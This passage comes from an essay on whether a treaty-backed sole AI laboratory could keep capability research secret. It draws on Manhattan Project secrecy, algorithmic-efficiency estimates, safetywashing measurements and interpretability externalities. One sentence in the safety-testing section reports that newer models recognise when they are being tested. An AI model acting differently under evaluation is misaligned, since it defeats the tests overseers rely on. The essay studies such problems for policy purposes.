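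The project also hid its purpose from Congress. Wellerstein notes that in one respect its leaders feared Congress more than German spies, because Congress could cut off the money. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumours of a weapon that could burn Berlin for a year, threatened to attack the budget in public unless the War Department explained it. The department refused, and he eventually gave in. Seven Indian scientists, who had arrived in the United States on a cultural exchange in January 1945, also learned of the project and asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers searched for a leak, but the visitors insisted that any technical person could have worked it out.

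The Soviet Union had been receiving reports on British uranium work since 1941. Its most useful source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and communist who arrived with the British team in December 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the next summer. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the weapon. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate who joined Los Alamos at 18, separately passed on information about implosion from late 1944. Both men were assigned to implosion work, so they did not need an open colloquium to learn about it. Compartmentalisation can limit what else a spy learns, but it cannot withhold the information he needs for his job.

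The Soviet Union tested a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949, when American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who had access to Soviet sources, put the saving at one to two years. Both figures depend on estimates of how long the programme would have taken without spies. Soviet scientists also checked much of what they received by experiment, which reduced the time saved.

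Uranium was also a serious constraint. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled being told that ore and oxide seized in Germany had saved about a year. A good description of a bomb was therefore worth roughly as much to the Soviet program as the seized uranium.

### The Smyth Report

Groves had commissioned an official history from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, before the bomb was ready. The government released it on 11 or 12 August 1945 (accounts differ). It described the physics of fission and the sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford (the plutonium works in Washington state).

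The Smyth Report was meant both to inform the public and to limit further disclosure. In the introduction, Smyth wrote that citizens could not decide policy wisely unless they were informed. Security officials supported publication because, as Smyth later recalled, they thought that complete secrecy was impossible with so many people involved, and that an official account would set a limit on what anyone else could reveal. In the foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also wanted more people named in the text because he feared that scientists seeking credit after the war would let secrets slip.

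Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, had a written rule for what could go in. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, sets it out in three parts, and every item had to satisfy at least one condition in each:

- It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or of real scientific interest and helpful to American scientists.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce it from what they knew once they learned that the project had succeeded.
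- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The Smyth Report, the project's official history, would have left out information on building the bomb itself under any interpretation of the release rules. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that much else was cut from the drafts, including material on ordnance, implosion, metallurgy and a good deal of chemistry. Groves thought most scientists could not do the metallurgical work anyway because they lacked the materials. The published chapter on Los Alamos barely goes beyond April 1943, and Hanford, which took a fifth of the project's resources, received two paragraphs. Chemists and metallurgists wrote angry letters to Smyth for years because the history had left them out.

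The limit affected people who had never held a clearance. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the Smyth Report and submitted a book based on them in 1946. One participant's child wrote to the Princeton Alumni Weekly that security concerns delayed the book until 1948 and that officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion.

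Tolman then chaired a committee of leading project scientists to decide what else the government could release. In November 1945 its members told Groves that there were probably good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but that this would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years. The senior reviewers who applied the policy went further in August 1946, arguing that even a year or two of secrecy about facts of nature did not serve the national welfare. In practice they were more cautious, and had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946.

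### Britain's share, and the law that ended it

Smyth's report needed British approval because of the Quebec Agreement, which Churchill and Roosevelt signed in August 1943. Britain had led the field in 1941, but as the American programme grew, Washington had largely stopped sharing information. The agreement restored the exchange. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or give information to third parties without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could exchange ideas freely, but the American government kept tighter control over information about the large production plants. The president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

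The arrangement with Britain brought first-rate physicists to Los Alamos, among them Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Groves relied on British assurances that the team was reliable and did not thoroughly check its members himself.

Congress ended the exchange with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which took effect on 1 January 1947. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a category called "restricted data". As Quist quotes it, this covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the commission found it could publish without harming the common defence and security. Ordinary classification starts when an official decides to restrict a document, but restricted data was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, hence the phrase "born secret", and stayed secret until the commissioners approved its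 release. Courts have never settled whether this rule can bind private citizens who work something out for themselves, which was the issue in the *Progressive* magazine case of 1979.

The Act also barred any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It made no exception for Britain, which had helped to discover many of the secrets it was now denied. Most members of Congress had never seen the Quebec Agreement, which was itself secret, and the Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that the Act would not have passed in that form if they had. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Nuclear cooperation between the two countries did not return to its wartime scale until 1958.

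### What carries over to an AI laboratory

The largest difference between the two cases is fissile material. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a working bomb, but the country still needed four years, mainly to build reactors and produce plutonium. Advanced AI also has a physical bottleneck, specialised chips, and a sole laboratory would depend on control of them. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a weapon, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability. A leaked training method could therefore reduce the computing power needed, whereas a leaked fact about fission could reduce the plutonium needed only slightly.

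Model weights have no good equivalent in the Manhattan Project. A spy who copied them would take something closer to a finished bomb than to Fuchs's notes. The project's record gives little reason to think a laboratory could protect them, because it failed to keep out the one foreign government that seriously tried to spy on it.

Smyth and Tolman's test transfers better to an AI laboratory, which could ask whether a small, competent outside team could rediscover a result within a year using a lawful amount of computing power. If so, secrecy would achieve little. But the 1945 test assumed that outsiders could do the experiments. Under the monopoly, a ban on large training runs would stop them, so they could not rediscover many findings about the strongest models. The laboratory would therefore keep the most secrets about the systems that outsiders could not examine.

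Breit's committee would be hard to copy today. It worked because there were few fission laboratories, nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and the fall of France had persuaded people who disliked secrecy to accept it. AI researchers number in the tens of thousands and post papers online themselves, so present-day advocates of strict control propose legal restrictions instead. *Restricted Research*, Article VIII of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would cover improvements in training efficiency, methods for training on consumer hardware, and better AI chips, whoever worked on them. A central agency would class research as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor the controlled research and prevent the banned research, which nobody could publish or teach. This is close to the born-secret rule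 of 1946, with an international body in place of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Compartmentalisation would cause the same problem at the laboratory as it did at Oak Ridge. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, a team testing a model for dangerous behaviour might not know that another team had changed the model's training. The laboratory could keep details of the method inside the training team and still tell everybody how the change might affect the model. Groves's officers did not make that distinction at Oak Ridge until a visitor noticed the danger.

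A multinational laboratory would also face the problem that Klaus Fuchs exposed, since it would have to trust each member state's vetting of its own scientists or redo it all. The treaty would need to guard against a repeat of the 1946 McMahon Act. If the host country's legislature could classify the results under its own law, the other members could lose access to work they had paid for and could not lawfully do at home.

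## Would publishing capability research undermine the laboratory's monopoly?

The compute threshold restricts only the amount of computation used to train a model, so outsiders could use any more efficient training method the laboratory published to build more capable models without exceeding the threshold. The main argument for keeping capability research secret is that publication would weaken the laboratory's monopoly in this way. The argument is weaker the sooner outsiders would make the same gains themselves.

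### A worked example

Hausenloy and colleagues' treaty would limit training runs outside the consortium to 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI never disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit, so only the consortium could have trained it under the treaty. But once algorithmic efficiency has improved twentyfold, a run of 10^24 FLOP yields a model as good as GPT-4. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a twentyfold improvement takes log 20 / log r years.

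Researchers disagree widely about r. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, or nearly 3x a year. It counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. Its main method gives 6x a year, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay that collects such estimates. Several of the researchers behind both papers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

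The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, tracks the least compute anyone had needed to reach each of several levels of ability between 2023 and 2025. The median improvement was 16x a year, and the average was 60x when Scher weighted the levels by his own judgement.

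| Gain per year | Source | Range of uncertainty | Years to a twentyfold gain | Years at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.5x to 64x | 2.7 | 7.4 to 0.7 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2x to 50x | 1.7 | 4.3 to 0.8 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 2x to 200x | 1.1 | 4.3 to 0.6 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 2x to 200x | 0.7 | 4.3 to 0.6 |

The range in the MIRI rows applies to Scher's overall guess of 20x for the following year. The range in the first row is wider than the original paper's because Epoch recalculated it with newer data.

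All of these estimates are shaky. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, tests become too easy within months, and developers tune models to do well on them. The Epoch essay's author, who contributed to some of the estimates, concedes that his method assumed every company had equally good software at any given time. A critic has calculated that correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times slower. His best guess is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2x and 50x. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader called its figures an overestimate but also thought 3x a year was too low.

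The compute used to train actual models suggests that at least the slower rates are realistic. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That is a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 22 months earlier and is a much weaker model, so efficiency must have improved by at least 2.4x a year. If it improved by 3x a year after that, a model like R1 could have been trained with less than 10^24 FLOP by about April 2026. Nobody now thinks of GPT-4 as especially dangerous, but the same arithmetic applies to any level of ability a treaty tries to prevent, and to Forethought's higher threshold of 10^27.

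If algorithmic efficiency improved twentyfold, Hausenloy and colleagues would have to cut their compute threshold to 5 × 10^22 FLOP to keep GPT-4's level of capability out of reach, and further gains would require further cuts. MIRI's draft *International Agreement* would require approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but not for smaller ones. After a 2,000-fold gain, which would take about seven years at 3x a year, a run could reach GPT-4's level without approval. The drafters expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

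Better chips would also make a hidden project cheaper. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.3x as much computation as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). This does not affect a threshold measured in FLOP, but combined with a 3x yearly gain in efficiency, it would cut the cost of a hidden project almost fourfold each year.

### How much of this progress comes from publication?

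Nobody has measured how much these rates depend on published research, but history suggests that a few papers mattered a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which most current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, which DeepMind published in 2022. If one laboratory had made both discoveries and kept them secret, outsiders would probably have progressed much more slowly for some years.

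Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at 10^18 FLOP or less and extrapolated to 10^23, so the exact share deserves little confidence. But their estimate fits Ho and colleagues' earlier finding that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2x, about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body could plan for a steady 3x a year, but it would get little warning of a jump like the Transformer.

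The Transformer's advantage also grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that gives a twofold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold gain at 10^25. Someone who vetted that method for publication with a small test would think it harmless, and only the laboratory could legally test it at full size. Some methods might help only in runs far above the threshold, and publishing those would do little harm as long as other countries stayed below it.

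Much of the remaining progress does not depend on papers. The Epoch essay attributes a large part of it to better training data, which companies describe in much less detail than their algorithms. Another part comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation requires access to the stronger model but no explanation of how its developer built it, so a laboratory that published nothing could still lose ground if outsiders could use its models freely. The rates of 16x and 60x therefore probably overstate how much progress secrecy about methods could prevent, although some studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found very fast progress.

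### Who gains from openness?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its first systematic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences. He examined how openness might affect two problems. The control problem is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to serve the common good. Openness, he wrote, may speed up AI development, make the race between developers closer, and bring more outsiders into the work.

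Bostrom thinks the effect on speed is fairly weak, although people who care mainly about those alive today have some reason to want faster progress. He worries more that publication would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. The leader then cannot pause without risking its lead. If a safeguard takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works, a team that spends those months on it may lose the lead to someone less careful. The leader also cannot accept a safeguard that makes its system a hundred times slower.

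A sole laboratory would have no lawful rivals, but it could safely make the halts that MAGIC plans only if nobody else was close behind. If it published its methods, countries outside the treaty and hidden projects in member countries would start from a better position, and a long pause would become riskier.

Bostrom also gives an argument for openness, which is that a small group could more easily make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than control most of the world's computing power. If everyone has the algorithms, computing power decides who leads, and the treaty would control computing power. A laboratory whose members controlled the world's chips could therefore probably publish a good deal without losing its monopoly. The argument fails if a modest number of chips is enough to build advanced AI. In that case, Bostrom warns, a small group could add one final idea to what everyone already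 knows and get there first.

His conclusions therefore depend on the kind of information. Openness about science and source code could tighten the race. He supports openness about goals and governance, and about safety methods if sharing them does not reveal too much else. He also thinks a project could publish in its early years and stop later, because early findings would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. However, nobody could then treat its early openness as a promise to share the results.

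Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask only whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress. They consider whether would-be attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether those attackers could understand and apply it, and how much else they would need. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and what it would take to put one in place.

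These factors explain why publication habits differ between fields. A software company can often fix a security flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, so researchers usually publish flaws after a short delay. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Knowing how to enrich uranium gives almost no help in defending against a nuclear bomb.

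A published training method would resemble the master-key case. The remedy would be to lower the compute threshold, but every member state would have to apply the new limit, cloud companies would have to refuse training runs they used to accept, and inspectors would have to track smaller groups of chips. Each reduction would also place some of the burden on lawful users.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a finding but could not discover it themselves, and so gain most from publication. A monopoly would enlarge this zone, because many researchers who can now work out a new training method themselves would be unable to run the large experiments needed to test it.

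Publishing an idea but withholding the code would do little to protect the monopoly. Code is most useful to less skilled people, and anyone who can organise a training run of nearly 10^24 FLOP could probably write it themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". Most of their examples concern deception, such as criminals faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone, rather than treaty evasion. Their conclusion therefore supports secrecy about training methods only indirectly, but the factors they list also favour secrecy.

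### Would outsiders rediscover the secrets?

One reply is that outsiders would soon find the same methods, so secrecy would only delay them. There is good evidence for this. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months.

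Once one team shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing it too, an effect Epoch compares to the four-minute mile. A sole laboratory would encourage rivals in the same way each time it announced a striking result, even if it kept its methods secret. It could avoid this only by hiding its achievements too, which its member states would be unlikely to accept.

The companies that copied o1 could run large experiments. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that follow the leaders, use much more for experiments than for their final training runs. The treaty would limit outsiders to small experiments, and methods that work in small tests often work less well at full scale. Rediscovery would therefore probably take longer than it does now, though nobody can say how much longer.

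Even a modest delay could be useful. Suppose outsiders would improve their efficiency by 3x a year without the laboratory's papers and by 6x with them. If the papers were secret, outsiders would take about a year longer to be able to train a GPT-4-level model with less than 10^24 FLOP. That year would be of little use unless the member states used it to agree on a lower threshold and find more of the world's chips.

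People who favour publication sometimes argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. A sole laboratory could not use this argument for work above the threshold, because no other group could lawfully do that work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument even for ordinary AI research, because every group could use it as an excuse. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

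### Could inspectors do their job without the secrets?

Inspectors need to be able to recognise unlawful projects. Suppose the laboratory has privately discovered how to train a dangerous model with 10^23 FLOP. Cloud companies and national inspectors, unaware of this, might mistake such a run for routine work. The researchers doing it might not realise the danger either. Publication would let all of them spot the warning signs, and independent experts could point out loopholes in the treaty.

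MIRI's *International Agreement* deals with part of this problem without disclosure. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only methods on an approved list and treat any new method as evidence of banned research. They would need to know which methods are allowed, but not what the laboratory has discovered. However, this would also stop some harmless new methods, and small runs would not be inspected.

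Secrecy would make it harder for member states to set the compute limit, because they would have to know how capable a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could be before they agreed to lower it. The laboratory would know this best. It could recommend a new limit without revealing the method behind it, or show the method to a few cleared inspectors. But if it suddenly asked for a limit twenty times lower, skilled outsiders would guess that it had found a major improvement and might go looking for it.

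The reply with the most serious consequences is that governments could make secrecy last much longer by banning research into better training methods outside the laboratory. MIRI's drafters think the ban is necessary because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Under such a ban, outsiders would have neither the laboratory's findings nor permission to look for their own, so any mistakes they might have caught would also go uncorrected for longer.

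### What AI companies do now

AI companies already withhold much of their capability research. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training compute, data or training method in its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Other leading American companies have since released long reports on their models' capabilities and testing, but these reports include little about training.

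In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The delay covers the period when a finding is most useful to competitors. A sole laboratory could adopt a similar delay to give member states time to lower the threshold before it published a method.

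Secrecy has not given the leading companies a long lead. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch described the lag as "constant-ish", although the developers of open models had fallen further behind in training compute. It expects the future gap to depend heavily on which companies choose to release their weights, and several have changed their policies. Meta promoted open release in 2024 but had moved away from it by 2026, while Baidu adopted it after DeepSeek's success.

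Open developers' three-month lag is a poor guide to how long a sole laboratory could stay ahead. They keep up partly by training on leading models' outputs, hiring people who worked on those models, and publishing useful ideas of their own, as DeepSeek has done. A treaty could restrict all three. Epoch AI thinks that clever methods and imitation probably cannot make up for having only a tenth of a competitor's compute. A sole laboratory would have a much bigger compute advantage than that, though efficiency gains could eventually let others build something dangerous with far less compute.

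## Can safety and interpretability results be published without giving away capabilities?

The simplest rule for a sole laboratory would be to classify capability research and publish safety and interpretability research. This seems to protect the compute threshold, since a better way to make a model refuse dangerous requests does not obviously help anyone train a stronger one. The laboratory would still have to decide how to treat findings that belong to both categories.

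### The case for publishing

A safety method protects people only if developers use it. Under the MAGIC treaty, companies could keep training models below the compute threshold, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that people could misuse those models. Many of them might have open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts today's open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard that users could not remove would do most of its good outside the laboratory, so keeping it secret would defeat its purpose.

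The same argument applies to people who break the treaty. A hidden project would be less dangerous if it used good safety methods, and it would be more likely to use them if they were freely available. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both countries gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI safety method may be harder to separate from the system it protects.

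Outside critics also find mistakes that insiders miss. BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, has two kinds of question. The ambiguous ones leave out the facts needed to answer them, so a model that picks a culprit anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The test's designers included the others, which supply the facts, for comparison. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, point out that Google DeepMind had reported scores on the second kind as a measure of safety, although those questions mostly test reading comprehension. They could make this criticism because the company had published the scores.

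Publishing a method does not guarantee that anyone will use it. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, but lacked strong enough incentives to adopt them. Member states of a sole laboratory could create that incentive by requiring every lawful developer to use certain safeguards, but they could hardly require a safeguard that only the laboratory's staff knew about.

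### Safety methods that make models stronger

The MAGIC paper's example of getting the same ability from a smaller black box shows how a safety finding can weaken the monopoly. Suppose a task now needs a black box trained with 10^24 FLOP, and the laboratory finds a way to do it with one trained with 10^23 FLOP, using ordinary software that engineers can read for the rest of the work. The new system would be easier to understand and limit.

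But another developer could apply the same technique to a black box of 10^24 FLOP. If the saving held at that size, the result would match a system that used to need 10^25 FLOP, so the safety method would in effect be a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency otherwise improved 3x a year, outsiders would need about two years to make that gain by themselves.

Some safer designs could be published without giving away much capability. The MAGIC paper mentions "Cognitive Emulations", systems that try to work through problems in human-like steps, and a design that keeps an AI's model of the world separate from the part that plans and acts. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that neither could compete with a black box that had more computing power, so someone who wanted the strongest possible system would gain little from reading about them. But developers would also have little reason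 to adopt them, because they would have to give up ability for safety, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax". A discovery that removed the tax would spread without any pressure on developers, but it would be much closer to capability research.

Training on human feedback has already followed this path. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, wanted to give an AI system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They then trained a model to predict people's choices and used its predictions to reward the robot during training. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements.

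OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 often continued a user's text when the user wanted it to follow an instruction. The feedback corrected this without making the small model more knowledgeable than GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year, and the chatbot's success drew many other companies into the market.

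Bucknall and colleagues cite human feedback as a safety technique with "capability externalities", or side effects on what a model can do. A sole laboratory that always published its safety research would have published the technique in 2017, and it is hard to call that a mistake. Developers also use human feedback to teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so without it, anyone who still built chatbots would have had fewer ways to control their behavior.

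Testing methods can also raise capability. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best performance out of it. One way is to tell the model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models. The prompt requires no further training, so a limit on training compute would not stop anyone from using it.

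### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, tried to replace arguments about what counts as safety research with a measurement. They checked whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation between models, and each model's position on it became its capability score. If B is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then the score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

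The researchers then ran the same models on safety tests, scored so that a higher number always meant a safer model. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if both rankings put the models in the same order and minus 100 per cent if one reverses the other. They repeated the comparison with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

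Ordinary tests of ability correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly is probably measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low.

| What the safety test rewards | Test | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI that is stronger than its supervisors) | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
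| Recognising everyday moral judgements | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Resisting written tricks that get round refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
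| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on about half of the tests closely tracked the models' ability. A developer could raise its scores on those tests just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score adds a model's calibration error to a second term that shrinks as its answers become more accurate. Suppose one model is 60 per cent sure of its answers and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is 95 per cent sure and right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so only the second term counts. It is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first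 model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, which makes the more accurate model's score about five times better. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

These results show that the label "safety" is a poor guide to what a finding contains. Ren and colleagues complain that people often count a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. If a laboratory sorted its findings by team or topic, a lot of capability research could reach the public as safety research, especially if its staff could get credit only by publishing.

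However, the correlations show that more capable models do better on many safety tests, which is little evidence that publishing a safety method would make models stronger. To test that, the laboratory could apply a method to a single model, keep everything else the same, and see whether the capability score rises along with the safety score. If it doesn't, publication would probably give away little, though the experiment could miss a method that improves capability only at a much larger scale. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers elsewhere have stopped controlling for capability.

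The topics with low or negative correlations are better candidates for publication. More able models did not resist jailbreaks better, and they agreed with users more readily, so progress on these problems has to come from something other than general ability. But a low correlation does not prove that a particular remedy has no side effects. Which topics qualify may also change. ANLI, a test built from questions that fooled the best models of the time, may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but now seems to measure little else.

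The study has other limits. Some of its authors had helped create tests that came out well, such as WMDP, though some had also worked on ETHICS, which did badly. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Casper and Mindermann report that some newer models have begun to recognise when they are being tested, which makes any safety score harder to trust. Safety tests can also lose their value once developers can train against them. Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, because it had no established tests.

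### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the actual calculations inside a model. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) considers the risk that publishing this work could advance capabilities, even though its purpose is to understand models that already exist. The paper argues that publication is clearly good unless it advances capabilities more than safety. Publication brings in new researchers, gives them credit, and makes them check their work more carefully because others will read it.

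They described three ways interpretability could advance capabilities. A researcher might discover an improvement directly, though they knew of no case where making a model easier to interpret had made it more capable. A finding might give someone else an idea for a better design. Good tools might also speed up ordinary development, because engineers who can see whether a model has learned a concept need fewer attempts to teach it.

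Interpretability research has already contributed to a more efficient model design. Researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. These seem to help a model learn from examples in its prompt. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper published in December 2022, drew on this work to design a model called H3. Most language models use attention, which compares each word in a text with the others, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation. H3 mostly replaces attention with a mechanism that needs only about 13 times as much computation when a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000.

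Earlier models built without attention had trouble recalling what came earlier in a text. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) reports that the H3 team therefore trained two-layer models on simple exercises, such as recalling the symbol that had followed a special marker. Each exercise had only 5,000 training examples. The interpretability work had in effect given the team a way to see, with little computation, what a replacement for attention lacked. This should worry a sole laboratory more than it worried Hobbhahn and Chan, because outsiders barred by treaty from running large experiments would have more use for a small one that predicted what a large model could do.

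It is less clear that H3 mattered. The blog post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents it as a real example of a danger that people had mostly discussed in theory, but considers it unlikely to become a leading design or bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter replied that no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted in the leading models. The commenter added that such advances are so rare that each case is weak evidence, but that a single success could have a very large effect.

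That exchange took place in 2023. One of H3's designers later co-designed Mamba, a related model that its designers also tested on an induction-head exercise, and companies including AI21 Labs and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba with attention. The interpretability work is only one of many influences on these models, but nobody could now say with confidence that this line of research came to nothing. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts also credits long study of attention's behavior with "numerous fundamental improvements", though he counts informal analysis as interpretability and others might not.

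People who want less publication argue that interpretability has added little to capabilities because it does not yet work well. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the more useful a tool is for safety, the more useful it is for capabilities. A commenter on their post went further, calling it "all one tech tree". Just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs, the commenter wrote, a theory of how neural networks work would have none for control and capability. If so, the laboratory could safely publish its interpretability research only while that research was of little use.

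Hobbhahn and Chan give solving superposition as an example of a possible useful finding. Models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. This is superposition, and it is one of the main reasons models are hard to read. Solving it might be a great advance for safety, but it might also lead to designs that need a tenth of the compute, the same gain as in the MAGIC example. Hobbhahn and Chan think a few findings of this size would account for most of the good and harm of publishing. A laboratory that had released five minor papers without trouble would therefore have learned little about the risk of releasing a major one.

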